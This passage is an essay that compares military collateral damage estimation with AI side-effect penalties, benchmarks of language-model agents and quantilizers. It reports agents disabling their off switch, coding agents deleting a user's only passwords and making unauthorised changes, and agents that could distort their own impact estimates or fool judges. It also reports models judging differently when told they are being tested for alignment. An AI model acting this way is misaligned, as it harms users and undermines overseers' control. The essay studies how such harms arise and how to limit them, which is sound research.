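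A good test score might not carry over to real use either. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to order a war. The researchers varied the chance of success, public support, the economic cost and the numbers of civilian and military victims. In one version they added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and the models judged differently. The study was about starting wars, not choosing targets, and it can't show which words in the sentence made the difference. But a military that tests a model's restraint should worry that the model behaves better when there are signs of a test.

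### What a reviewer can tell from one file

A good reviewer can correct some of the selection effects described earlier with only the file and enough time. Casualties still matter when they fall under the limit, so the reviewer can refuse a strike on a lookout if the estimate is 12 casualties and the limit is 15. The reviewer can also catch some misidentified targets by gathering evidence that the software did not use, although one file won't show how often the system makes such mistakes.

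If an estimate is too low because of how the strike was selected, a reviewer can't correct it from the file alone. Suppose a file has an estimate of 8 and comes from one of the two sources in the earlier model, whose strikes had average true harms of 20 and 6. The best guess at the true harm is halfway between the estimate and the source's average, so it is 14 for the first source and 7 for the second. With a limit of 10, the reviewer should send the first file to a higher authority but not the second. The two files could look identical, so the reviewer can only know this from the record of each source's earlier strikes.

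Total harm is just as hard to see. A reviewer who approves five strikes a day, each with an estimate of 8, cannot tell from those files whether colleagues approved ten others or a thousand.

The reviewer depends on whoever made the proposal to supply alternatives. Anyone might think to ask about bombing a factory at night, but it is much harder to guess that a fighter drives alone along a quiet road on Thursdays, or that a drone will be free to follow him, because those facts are in surveillance records and flight schedules that the file leaves out. The reviewer can reject the strike on his home, but if the system still searches for the quickest strikes, it will probably propose one on somebody else's home next.

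## How do AI impact measures price side effects, and do they fail in the same way?

An impact measure counts side effects against an option while the software is still comparing it with others. It acts earlier than a decision to reject one strike, which doesn't change what the system looks for next.

AI researchers developed these penalties for reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. Designers can easily reward such an agent for carrying a box across a room, but they can't list everything it should leave alone on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, express the usual remedy as a general charge for disturbing the world:

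**total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline**

The deviation measures how far the world now differs from the baseline. The weight, β here and λ in most other papers, sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of deviation. A robot shouldn't break a vase to cross a room a second faster, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette. A suitable weight makes the penalty for breaking the vase larger than the value of the second saved, and the penalty for breaking the eggs smaller than the value of the omelette.

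### Measuring what an agent has made harder

One simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. But the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does one thing it can't undo, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts how many states of the world the agent has made harder to reach:

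**deviation = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)**

The sum runs over every state s. In a world without chance, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. A "discounted" version also shrinks R with each step needed to reach s. Because of the "max", states that have become easier to reach add nothing to the sum.

Researchers test these measures in gridworlds, simple simulated grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step.

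Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short route takes 5 steps and the long one 7, and that the world has ten states, all reachable at first. Pushing the box into the corner puts eight of them out of reach, and pushing it right puts two out of reach. If the agent pays the penalty once, its totals are:

- **Corner:** 50 − 5 − 0.8β
- **Right:** 50 − 7 − 0.2β

The agent takes the longer, safer route when β is between about 3.3 and 215. Above 215, even that route scores less than zero, so the agent does better by staying where it is.

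Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

**penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|**

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i after taking action a in state s. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total reward the agent could expect after doing nothing, so that the units don't matter, and then multiply it by λ. In the box world, an auxiliary goal might give 10 points for moving the box to the left wall. Pushing the box into the corner reduces the reward the agent could expect for that goal from 10 to 0, which adds 10 to the penalty before scaling.

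The vertical bars mean that an agent is also penalized for becoming more able to achieve its goals. Turner and colleagues intended this, because an agent that disabled its own off switch could pursue almost any goal better, and they wanted a large penalty for that.

### Compared with what?

Every impact measure needs a baseline, and each of the three common choices has produced bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
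|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent started | The agent stops other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good results |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent ignores harm that arrives later |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the starting state baseline with a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

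The inaction baseline removes that incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But if the belt carries a vase instead, and the agent is rewarded for saving it from falling off the end, an intact vase counts as a deviation because the vase would have broken without the agent. The agent therefore saves the vase, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break so that it avoids the penalty.

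Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized once for each action and gains nothing by undoing it later. But an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt escapes the penalty, because the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase, since it assumes inaction only from the latest step. Designers can fix this by simulating what would happen next with and without the action, if they have a good enough simulator.

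Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent should sometimes undo its effects. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase. With a stepwise inaction baseline and a simulated future, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. They conclude that researchers still need a baseline that separates good undoing from bad.

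Proportionality works much like stepwise inaction, which seemed to be the wrong baseline for the rocket factory. But an agent that could choose between striking at noon and at two in the morning would do fine with that baseline, because a penalty that counted deaths would be six at noon and zero at night. The commander's difficulty was having only one option to compare with the baseline.

### What the early experiments found

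Krakovna and colleagues ran every combination of baseline and measure in their gridworlds 20 times. They gave each agent a hidden score for how well it did what the designers wanted, where 1 was the best behaviour and 0 was the bad behaviour the gridworld was built to reveal.

In the box world, relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline, while the simple measure scored 0. In the sushi world, these two measures scored 0 with the starting state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines. In the vase world, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 there, so a badly chosen penalty caused harm that would otherwise have been rare.

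The researchers also used the hidden score to choose each penalty's weight in each world. They tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best. Real designers can't count on having such a score.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds. The full method got the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three, and an ordinary agent in two. But the full method planned with a perfect model of the world. A version that learned without a model disabled its off switch, because most of the effect came later. The auxiliary goals could be random, and in one world five of them were enough.

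These worlds have at most a few dozen states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much harder test, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns reward for making or removing certain cells. It earns nothing for green cells, so any damage to them is a side effect. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained an agent with a penalty based on a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, and compared it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

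| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

This is a good result for a penalty that nobody had designed with green cells in mind. But the strongest reduction came on the task the researchers had used to tune their settings, and they tested agents in the same environments they had trained them in. Side effects tended to rise as the number of training environments grew. The agent was also sensitive to the penalty's weight, λ. It trained well with a final λ of 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving at higher values.

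A cruder penalty, applied to any cell that differed from its starting value, protected green cells even better on two of the tasks, but the agent using it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, that agent usually earned no reward, because the world kept changing regardless of what the agent did.

### Side effects of language model agents

Recent research is mostly about agents built on language models, which send emails, edit files and run commands for a user. These agents cause side effects while doing ordinary, harmless tasks.

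*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls changes the user didn't authorise "collateral damage". The researchers gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In a typical failure, a model cancels a whole series of meetings when the user asked it to cancel one. Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

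Many of these failures involved unclear requests, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two. The models were supposed to ask which one, but they acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of such runs. On clear requests, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The overall rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models completed similar shares of their tasks.

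Coding agents can do more damage. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder containing two junk files and the only copy of some passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents shown in the paper deleted the passwords. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs when the software around them let them carry on freely, and in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent when it asked before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent, depending on the software.

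On matched scenarios, Claude Code overstepped 17.1 per cent of the time when the prompt didn't spell out what it was allowed to touch, and never when the prompt did. So the agents can follow stated limits but are much worse at guessing them, which is the problem impact measures were meant to solve.

In *SNARE* (2026), 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions. The researchers designed those tasks to provoke overstepping, so the rate in daily use is probably lower.

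All three benchmarks measure whether an action was authorised, which is a different thing from harm. Two other papers tested penalties.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a small language model to do tasks with real computer commands. One version was rewarded only for success, and the other was also penalised for each action on a list of destructive acts. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66 with the penalty. Both versions succeeded about one time in ten, and the difference was within the noise. The penalised agent took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with 4 for the other, so it didn't avoid harm simply by doing less. But in a separate test with a penalty and no reward for success, the agent's success rate fell to zero in every run. Success was so rare in the main test that the result is weak evidence of how a penalty would affect a capable agent's success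 rate.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. Instead of auxiliary goals, they used five smaller models that scored each option for such things as harm and honesty. An option's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of the safest option. They tried this in text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that comes with human labels for the unethical choices. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

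| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |

The "target" works by adjusting the weight, λ, after each step. λ rises if the agent committed a violation and falls if it didn't. Collateral damage estimation has never had this kind of feedback from what actually happened. The feedback depends on somebody seeing what happened. Overman and Bayati show that the method copes with limited noise and delay in the reports, but if video keeps missing the dead, as it did in Mosul, the software would record a safe step and lower λ for the next strike.

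### A price inside the search

A penalty in the objective helps most with one of the five selection effects described earlier, the gap below the casualty limit. If the penalty were large enough, the software would choose the quiet road over the fighter's home even under a limit of 15, as the earlier example showed.

Unlike a limit, a penalty lets a large enough reward outweigh any amount of harm. Suppose β is 50 in the box world and something blocks the longer route. Pushing the box into the corner then scores 45 − 40 = 5, so the agent does it. A limit might have required someone senior to decide whether to allow the push.

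Lindner and colleagues note that λ can be read as the penalty weight implied by a limit on impact, at which a penalized agent behaves like one that obeys the limit. But that weight depends on the options available. A weight that keeps harm low when safe options require the agent to give up little reward may be far too low when they require it to give up much more.

Overman and Bayati's method partly reopens the gap, because λ, the penalty for violations, falls whenever the agent commits fewer of them than its target allows. In the games, with a target of 10 per cent, each step without a violation lowered λ by 0.01 and each full violation raised it by 0.09, so nine steps without a violation cancelled out one full violation. If violations increase the agent's reward, λ will keep falling until the agent commits another. Officers might similarly treat a daily cap on endangered civilians as a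 quota.

Penalties also help an agent choose less harmful alternatives. A reinforcement learning agent compares the actions open to it, so it doesn't need a reviewer to think of the night raid. This works only for options the software considers. In Overman and Bayati's method, the smaller models score only the candidates that the main agent proposes. If it proposed three ways to bomb a fighter's home, they could at best pick the least harmful or fall back on doing nothing. The games supplied about five options at each step, so this weakness could not show up in the results.

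### Errors and totals

Errors in an impact measure could have worse effects than errors in CDE. A planner who wants a strike approved can resubmit it a few times with a smaller bomb, as staff did before Hawija. An agent in training tries actions millions of times and keeps whatever scores well, so if the measure underestimates the impact of some actions, the agent is likely to find them.

In most of the gridworld experiments this problem hardly arose, because the software had exact information about what would happen if the agent did nothing. SafeLife is a better test because its agent trained for almost four million steps against a fixed, imperfect estimate of its impact. A separate count of green cells still showed less damage. That is encouraging, although a more capable agent would presumably be better at finding errors in the estimate.

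A capable agent might also be able to change the estimate. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that an agent has to estimate its impact from its own model of the world, which gives it an incentive to distort that model so that its actions look harmless. They found little research on this. In CDE, by contrast, the person who proposes a strike doesn't normally write the population tables.

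Li and Shi avoided learned judges for a similar reason, since agents eventually learn to fool them. They used fixed rules that a program can check, such as whether a command deletes a database. Penalising an agent for departing from its old behaviour is not enough either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with imperfect automatic checks, concludes that such a penalty limits how much behaviour changes but not in what direction.

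Impact penalties start with an advantage over the casualty worksheet in accounting for total side effects. The worksheet has no line for other strikes, whereas an agent's reward, including the penalty, adds up over every step. Ten actions with the same deviation incur ten times the penalty of one, so if a system found ten times as many targets, its total penalty would also be ten times as large.

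Naiff and Goel describe a penalty that doesn't add up this way. It penalizes the change in deviation at each step, and over a whole run these changes cancel out, leaving only the difference at the end. An agent that locked someone in a room for a day and let them out before the end would receive almost no penalty.

Total side effects are even harder to account for when several agents act separately. Suppose two robots each lock one of a building's two exits at the same moment, neither expecting the other to do so. Each compares its action with doing nothing, finds that people could still leave by the other door, and receives only a small penalty, even though together they have trapped everyone inside. An agent might also escape a penalty on its own power by building a second agent that the penalty doesn't cover. Naiff and Goel discuss this as a flaw in measures based on what the agent itself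 can do.

Some newer systems do keep a running total. *POLAR* (2026), a method for agents that use software tools, assesses a whole sequence of actions, producing a hard stop for steps that can't be reversed and a cumulative loss for the sequence.

### Harm that nobody measures

A casualty worksheet counts only the harms listed on it. Impact measures don't need such a list, so in principle they should do better than CDE at catching harms that their designers left out. The SafeLife agent, for example, spared many green cells although its designers never specified that green cells mattered.

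Still, the measures miss different side effects. The SafeLife score covered only green cells, so the results would not have shown other kinds of damage. The agent saw only the 25 by 25 cells around itself, and Turner and colleagues warn that its estimates may leave out effects further away. Li and Shi's penalty covers only the acts on its list.

The baseline can hide harm too. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee while it drives.

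Errors in the software's model of the world cause the same problem for impact measures as for collateral damage estimates. If the model leaves out a family in the building, the penalty for their deaths is zero whatever the value of λ.

### Agents that ask permission

Most people who use a language model agent today can't rewrite its objective, but they can approve or reject its actions one at a time, much as a commander reviews strikes.

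| Targeting | An agent that needs approval |
|---|---|
| A candidate strike | One proposed command, edit or message |
| Upstream selection | The planning that led the agent to propose it |
| The casualty estimate | A label such as "reversible" or "irreversible" |
| The casualty limit | The rule for when the agent has to ask |
| The commander | The user who clicks "approve" |

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent proposes deleting a folder of old photographs. The user can see the command and check whether the folder matters. But the agent doesn't mention that it could empty a cache of temporary files instead, so the user is in the position of the officer who saw only the strike on the home.

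Researchers are improving the labels that mark which actions can be undone. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), the software classifies every action as reversible or irreversible. It can roll back the reversible ones, and it puts the others, such as sending an email, through a stricter procedure. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes instead of two, because permission to use a tool doesn't show whether a mistake with it can be undone. On recorded runs, their check stopped the relevant action for approval in all 29 successful attacks that could be traced to an action. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data caught 18. Their check added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs.

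So checking actions individually can prevent a lot of damage with few interruptions. Asking more often interferes more with the work. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling three models to confirm before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent, but also cut the share of tasks they completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Neither result covers the cumulative effect of many actions. An agent might make 200 small edits, each correctly labeled reversible when the user or a rule allows it, yet the whole sequence may not be reversible. Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depends partly on what has changed since the action, so the first edit may be hard to undo after 199 others have built on it.

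### Where the comparison with war breaks down

An enemy adapts to the attacker's penalty for harm, unlike a conveyor belt, which moves at the same speed whatever the agent's penalty is. If fighters learn that an attacker counts each civilian death heavily against a strike, they have more reason to stay close to civilians. A higher penalty could then put more people in danger around each target, even while it makes the attacker more careful. None of the gridworlds or games described here tests for this.

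Most impact measures assign no penalty to inaction, which is reasonable for a cleaning robot. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is disastrous for software driving a car on a motorway. When an army is under rocket fire, the deaths that would result from holding back are part of the baseline, so the penalty excludes them. They affect the decision only if somebody has included them in the task reward.

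The proportionality rule also lets attackers knowingly trade some civilian deaths for military gain. A weight in an objective can represent this trade, but somebody has to choose the weight. Krakovna and colleagues could pick their weight, β, by checking a hidden score that stood for what the designers wanted. No such score exists for proportionality, because experts who accept the rule can't agree on how many deaths a given target is worth. Some acts, such as deliberately attacking civilians, are also forbidden whatever the military gain. A finite penalty can't guarantee that an AI will avoid them, because a large enough reward could outweigh it.

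The most basic difference is that many impact measures penalise change, while CDE counts people. Lindner and colleagues imagine software that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Measures that penalise any change can also discourage helpful ones, like moving families away from a target.

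Attainable utility preservation bases the penalty on what the agent itself could still achieve. After the noon strike on the rocket factory, the penalty would count the wrecked machines if any of the agent's auxiliary goals involved using them. It would count the deaths of the six workers only as far as they affected those goals, which might be hardly at all. Designers could add goals that depend on the workers staying alive, but the software would then need information about who was in the building.

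## What would keep side effects priced when candidates are chosen by optimisation?

A reviewer who receives one finished proposal can't restore a consideration that planners or software ignored during the search, so most fixes have to be made before review. Five changes might help. They address different selection effects, so a military or an AI developer would probably need several at once.

### Charge for every expected casualty

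Casualties below the limit stop being free if each one counts against a candidate. For the fighter whom an air force can hit on the road or at home, the price at which the system switches to the road is the extra surveillance divided by the casualties avoided:

**350 minutes / 11 casualties ≈ 32 minutes of surveillance**

The arithmetic can't determine how much drone time avoiding a civilian casualty is worth. A senior commander would have to set that figure, which may be the most useful part of the change, because it would be hard to sign an order that valued a civilian casualty at 20 minutes of drone time. Planners already make this trade without writing it down. Under Wolf's test, which weighs the benefit to civilians against the military burden, staff who reject the road strike as not feasible have in effect decided that 350 minutes matter more than 11 people.

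No single price works for every target. If following the fighter took 24 hours, the options would tie at 130 minutes per casualty, and a system that priced each casualty at 32 minutes would go back to bombing the home. Because a valuable enough target can outweigh any price, commanders should also keep the casualty limit, so that the worst cases still go to someone senior.

An AI agent's objective can include a weighted penalty for side effects, called an impact penalty, which researchers have tested in gridworlds, text games and a small language model. Lindner and colleagues warn that where ordinary actions have large, unpredictable effects, a penalty on all change either stops the agent from acting or is too weak to prevent harm. A penalty on expected casualties alone should have less of this problem. No military appears to have said publicly that its targeting software includes such a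 penalty.

### Send the least harmful alternative too

Reviewers could compare options if every candidate came with the least harmful alternative considered, that alternative's casualty estimate, and the reason for rejecting it. The file on the home strike would then also show the road strike. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the extra surveillance was worth it, but would know there was a choice. Similarly, an AI agent that asked to delete a folder of photographs would have to mention that it could empty the cache instead.

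A planner who wants to bomb the home could list something even worse as the alternative, such as bombing the whole street. To prevent this, a separate team could produce the alternatives, or the software could log every option it scored so that auditors could check a sample. Reviewers should also expect the alternative to be somewhat more harmful than estimated, because of the optimizer's curse.

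The most serious objection is that comparing alternatives takes time. When a rocket crew is about to fire, a defender doesn't have six hours to look for a better option, and people under the rockets may die while staff compare alternatives. Chatham House (2018) notes that the duty to take feasible precautions covers both planned attacks and those in the heat of battle, but that forces apply it differently. In the rocket case, the comparison might be one spoken sentence about whether the strike can wait until the launcher leaves the street.

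The objection is much weaker for a junior fighter asleep at home. In one account from Gaza, the air force bombed a house seven hours after officers had located their target there, longer than the road strike would have taken.

The United States manual tells commanders to choose the less harmful objective when other factors are equal, so they should already be making some comparison. But a rule requiring every file to include the rejected alternative seems to be only a proposal, both in targeting and for AI agents.

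### Put a budget on the total

Penalising expected casualties and comparing alternatives can make each strike less harmful, but total casualties can still rise as the number of strikes grows. A budget limits the expected casualties from all strikes together over a week or a campaign.

AI researchers have a standard way to write this down, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget, d, for the total:

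**maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d**

Many methods solve this by turning the budget into a penalty. The agent maximises reward − λ × (cost − d), and the training program raises λ when the cost exceeds the budget d and lowers it when the cost is below d. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a high final λ means the agent is giving up a lot of reward to reduce the cost.

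Suppose an air force has 60 hours of surveillance a week and plenty of targets like the fighter, and its software is set to maximise the number of strikes.

| Weekly budget | Home strikes | Road strikes | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 0 | 4,320 |
| 120 | 9 | 9 | 117 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If we ignore rounding, the middle row implies the same price as before, about 32 minutes per casualty, because at any other price the software would rank one kind of strike above the other. So commanders who can't agree on a price could set a budget and see what price it implies. Here they would also see that the larger budget results in eight more strikes and 107 more casualties than the smaller one.

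A budget for average harm can still allow some very harmful weeks. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard methods on simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards, and ran each trained robot 100 times. The budget was 25 units of cost per run. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the methods exceeded the budget even on average. One kept its average cost to 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139, and it earned only about a ninth of the reward of the best methods.

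Stricter constraints didn't solve this. In the task Tetteh and Fleming studied most closely, the robots stopped earning reward before their worst runs came within the budget. But in two simulated locomotion tasks, several methods kept both the reward and the worst runs at acceptable levels. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often a robot can be safe and successful in the same run. If that carries over to targeting, a budget would prevent few strikes where fighters often use quiet roads, but where they never leave crowded buildings, its main effect would be to prevent strikes.

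A budget therefore also needs a limit on each action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes calculating that limit from the remaining budget and time. An air force that had used 100 of its weekly budget of 120 expected casualties by Wednesday would face a lower limit per strike for the rest of the week.

People usually worry that officers will treat the budget as a quota, as one scholar feared with Israel's cap of 500 endangered civilians a day. The standard method makes this more likely, since λ can fall to zero while there is budget left, and the software then goes back to giving casualties no weight. A minimum price would fix that part of the problem. If it were set a little above 32 minutes, the software would choose the road on Monday morning even with the whole budget unspent.

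People's behaviour is harder to correct than λ, but it would help if commanders didn't judge officers by the number of targets they produce, or shrink next week's budget because this week's went unused. The Israeli cap, which Kingsley reports, is the only known trial of a budget in targeting, and it ended too soon to show whether it restrained officers or encouraged them.

Some lawyers distrust totals for a different reason. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025), an essay on international humanitarian law (IHL), calls it laudable that the rule applies only to single, concrete attacks. An article in JUSTICE explains that if attackers judge a campaign as a whole, they can offset very harmful attacks with less harmful ones. But a budget can avoid this if it serves only as an additional limit. Each strike would still have to be proportionate by itself,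 and unused budget would never excuse one that wasn't.

### Correct the estimates for selection

A check tends to pass the strikes whose harm staff have underestimated. The remedy mentioned earlier, pulling each estimate towards the average for its source, has a general form:

**corrected estimate = source average + w × (estimate − source average)**

The weight w is the variance of true harm divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. In the earlier example, the first source's strikes had an average true harm of 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and the limit was 10. The size of the typical error then makes a great difference:

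| Standard deviation of the error | w | An estimate of 8 becomes | Highest raw estimate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 17.6 | None |

With the correction, a unit that watches its targets less gets fewer strikes approved instead of more, so planners have a reason to watch longer.

The correction is unfair to some good candidates. Striking an empty warehouse proposed by a source with a bad record would look dangerous to civilians until someone examined the target more closely. Planners could also cheat by grouping a strike on a home with strikes on warehouses, so someone else should decide which group each strike belongs to.

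A second remedy is to have an independent team estimate the harm of the strikes that passed. In the example with an error of 4, a second team with unrelated errors would get about 13.9 on average instead of 7.7, so commanders could see before any strike how much selection had biased the first estimates. The errors must be unrelated because a second estimate from the same data can repeat the first one's mistakes. In Gaza, a second estimate from the same phone data would have missed the same crowded houses.

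Companies face this problem when they test several versions of a website and adopt the one with the best result. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta, 2025) proposes a correction whose strength varies between experiments.

No correction works best in every case. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several in simulations. Using separate data to choose an option and to estimate its value removed the bias best when the options were similar. Leaving the estimate uncorrected was best when they differed greatly. Corrections can also make an estimate noisier. This suggests that correction matters most for a long list of similar candidates, such as junior fighters in family homes.

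AI developers can do something similar when a language model writes several answers and a second model picks the best. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the score of any answer that is unlike those the second model scores reliably. In targeting, staff would raise the casualty estimate whenever a place was unfamiliar or surveillance was limited.

The other remedies depend on the third, comparing estimates with casualties counted on the ground, because it supplies the figures for w. No military appears to have published such a comparison, and until one does, any correction will rest partly on guesswork. A cautious guess may still be better than assuming that selection has no effect.

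### Search less hard

The objective will always leave something out, so the fifth change limits how far the software can exploit the omission. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from a base distribution of options, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by the objective and picks at random from, say, the best tenth instead of taking the single best.

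MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that sampling from the best tenth of options can't make any option more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Expected harm therefore can't exceed ten times that of the base distribution, even if nobody has measured it. For the best hundredth, the factor is 100.

Suppose careful planners misidentify 2 targets in 100 and each mistake kills five people who weren't counted in the estimate. That averages 0.1 uncounted deaths per strike. A quantilizer that samples from the best tenth of such planners' proposals would cause at most ten times that, or an average of 1 uncounted death per strike. This is a weak limit, but an ordinary optimiser doesn't have even that, because it might choose a kind of strike that the planners would almost never have proposed.

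The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The base distribution is tolerably safe.** If the base is what officers proposed under very loose rules, the quantilizer can multiply the harm they were already causing.
- **Omitted effects are mostly bad.** Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee fails if the objective can also leave out unlimited benefits.
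- **The choices don't combine badly.** After three choices from the best tenth, a particular sequence can be 1,000 times as likely as before. This matters if the harm comes from the combination, such as cutting every road out of a city. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but assumes that the costs are independent.

Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading objectives. In one, the designer wanted a robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and an ordinary agent learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the ordinary agent at the real goal in all three tasks, but in two of them they did somewhat worse than a program that simply imitated people.

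Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a related result for language models. If a developer always takes the highest-scoring answer, generating more answers eventually selects for errors in the score. Picking at random from a fixed top share of the answers keeps this problem from growing as more are generated. But taking the top answer works about as well when the developer chooses the number of answers carefully, and Sriraman and Block expect most developers to keep taking the top answer.

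Whether a military should pick at random from the top tenth of options, instead of taking the top one, depends on what its software is looking for. A random pick reduces the damage from a bad objective but gives up some of the benefit of a good one. In the earlier example of a search through 100 ways to hit one target, the most convenient option had a true harm of 25.0, and a random pick from the most convenient tenth would have about 23.5. If the software looks for the lowest casualty estimate instead, the option with the lowest estimate has a true harm of 12.9, and a random pick from the lowest tenth has about 15.0.

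Random choice also fits badly with the duty to minimise harm, since a commander can't easily justify killing more people because of a random draw. It might suit an earlier stage, such as deciding which leads analysts should follow. Quantilizers have had small trials in simulations, but apparently none in targeting.

### Does a price on lives make killing easier?

Many people will object to the first change whatever its effects. JURIST calls it surprising that humanitarian law lets attackers plan for civilian deaths at all, and putting a number in an objective makes that planning more explicit. Dorsey argues that proportionality is meant to be difficult because so much is at stake, and that casualty limits risk reducing civilians to "mere data points". Dorsey also argues that commanders who keep following a machine's recommendations may lose the ability to judge for themselves.

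If a strike's score includes civilian casualties, an officer could come to feel that a good score already justifies the deaths. But leaving casualties out of the score doesn't make anyone deliberate about them. Software that ranks strikes by speed gives civilian casualties zero weight as long as they stay below the limit.

It would help to use the side-effect score only for deciding which strikes to propose. The commander would then judge each strike without seeing the score, and a good score would never count as a reason to approve. The software should also exclude some acts, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, however well they score. This would reduce the danger Dorsey describes but not remove it, because the commander would still see only the strikes selected using the score.

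A deeper version of the objection is that no common scale exists. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that a single utility function runs into trouble when a system has several objectives that can't be reduced to one another. Someone who agrees can still support sending the least harmful alternative with each candidate, because a person can then compare the two without stating how much harm a given benefit is worth.

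### Harm that nobody can count

If software is penalised for some kinds of harm and not others, it will tend to shift towards the kinds that carry no penalty. A civilian who lives alone and whom the software mistakes for a fighter would still appear to be a low-penalty target.

A flat penalty on every strike could cover part of this. If a quick process misidentifies 10 targets in 100 and each mistake kills five people, the estimate for each of its strikes should include an extra 0.5 expected deaths. At 32 minutes per casualty, that adds 16 minutes to each quick strike, compared with about 3 for a careful process that misidentifies 2 in 100. To set the penalty, the military would need to measure how often each process is wrong.

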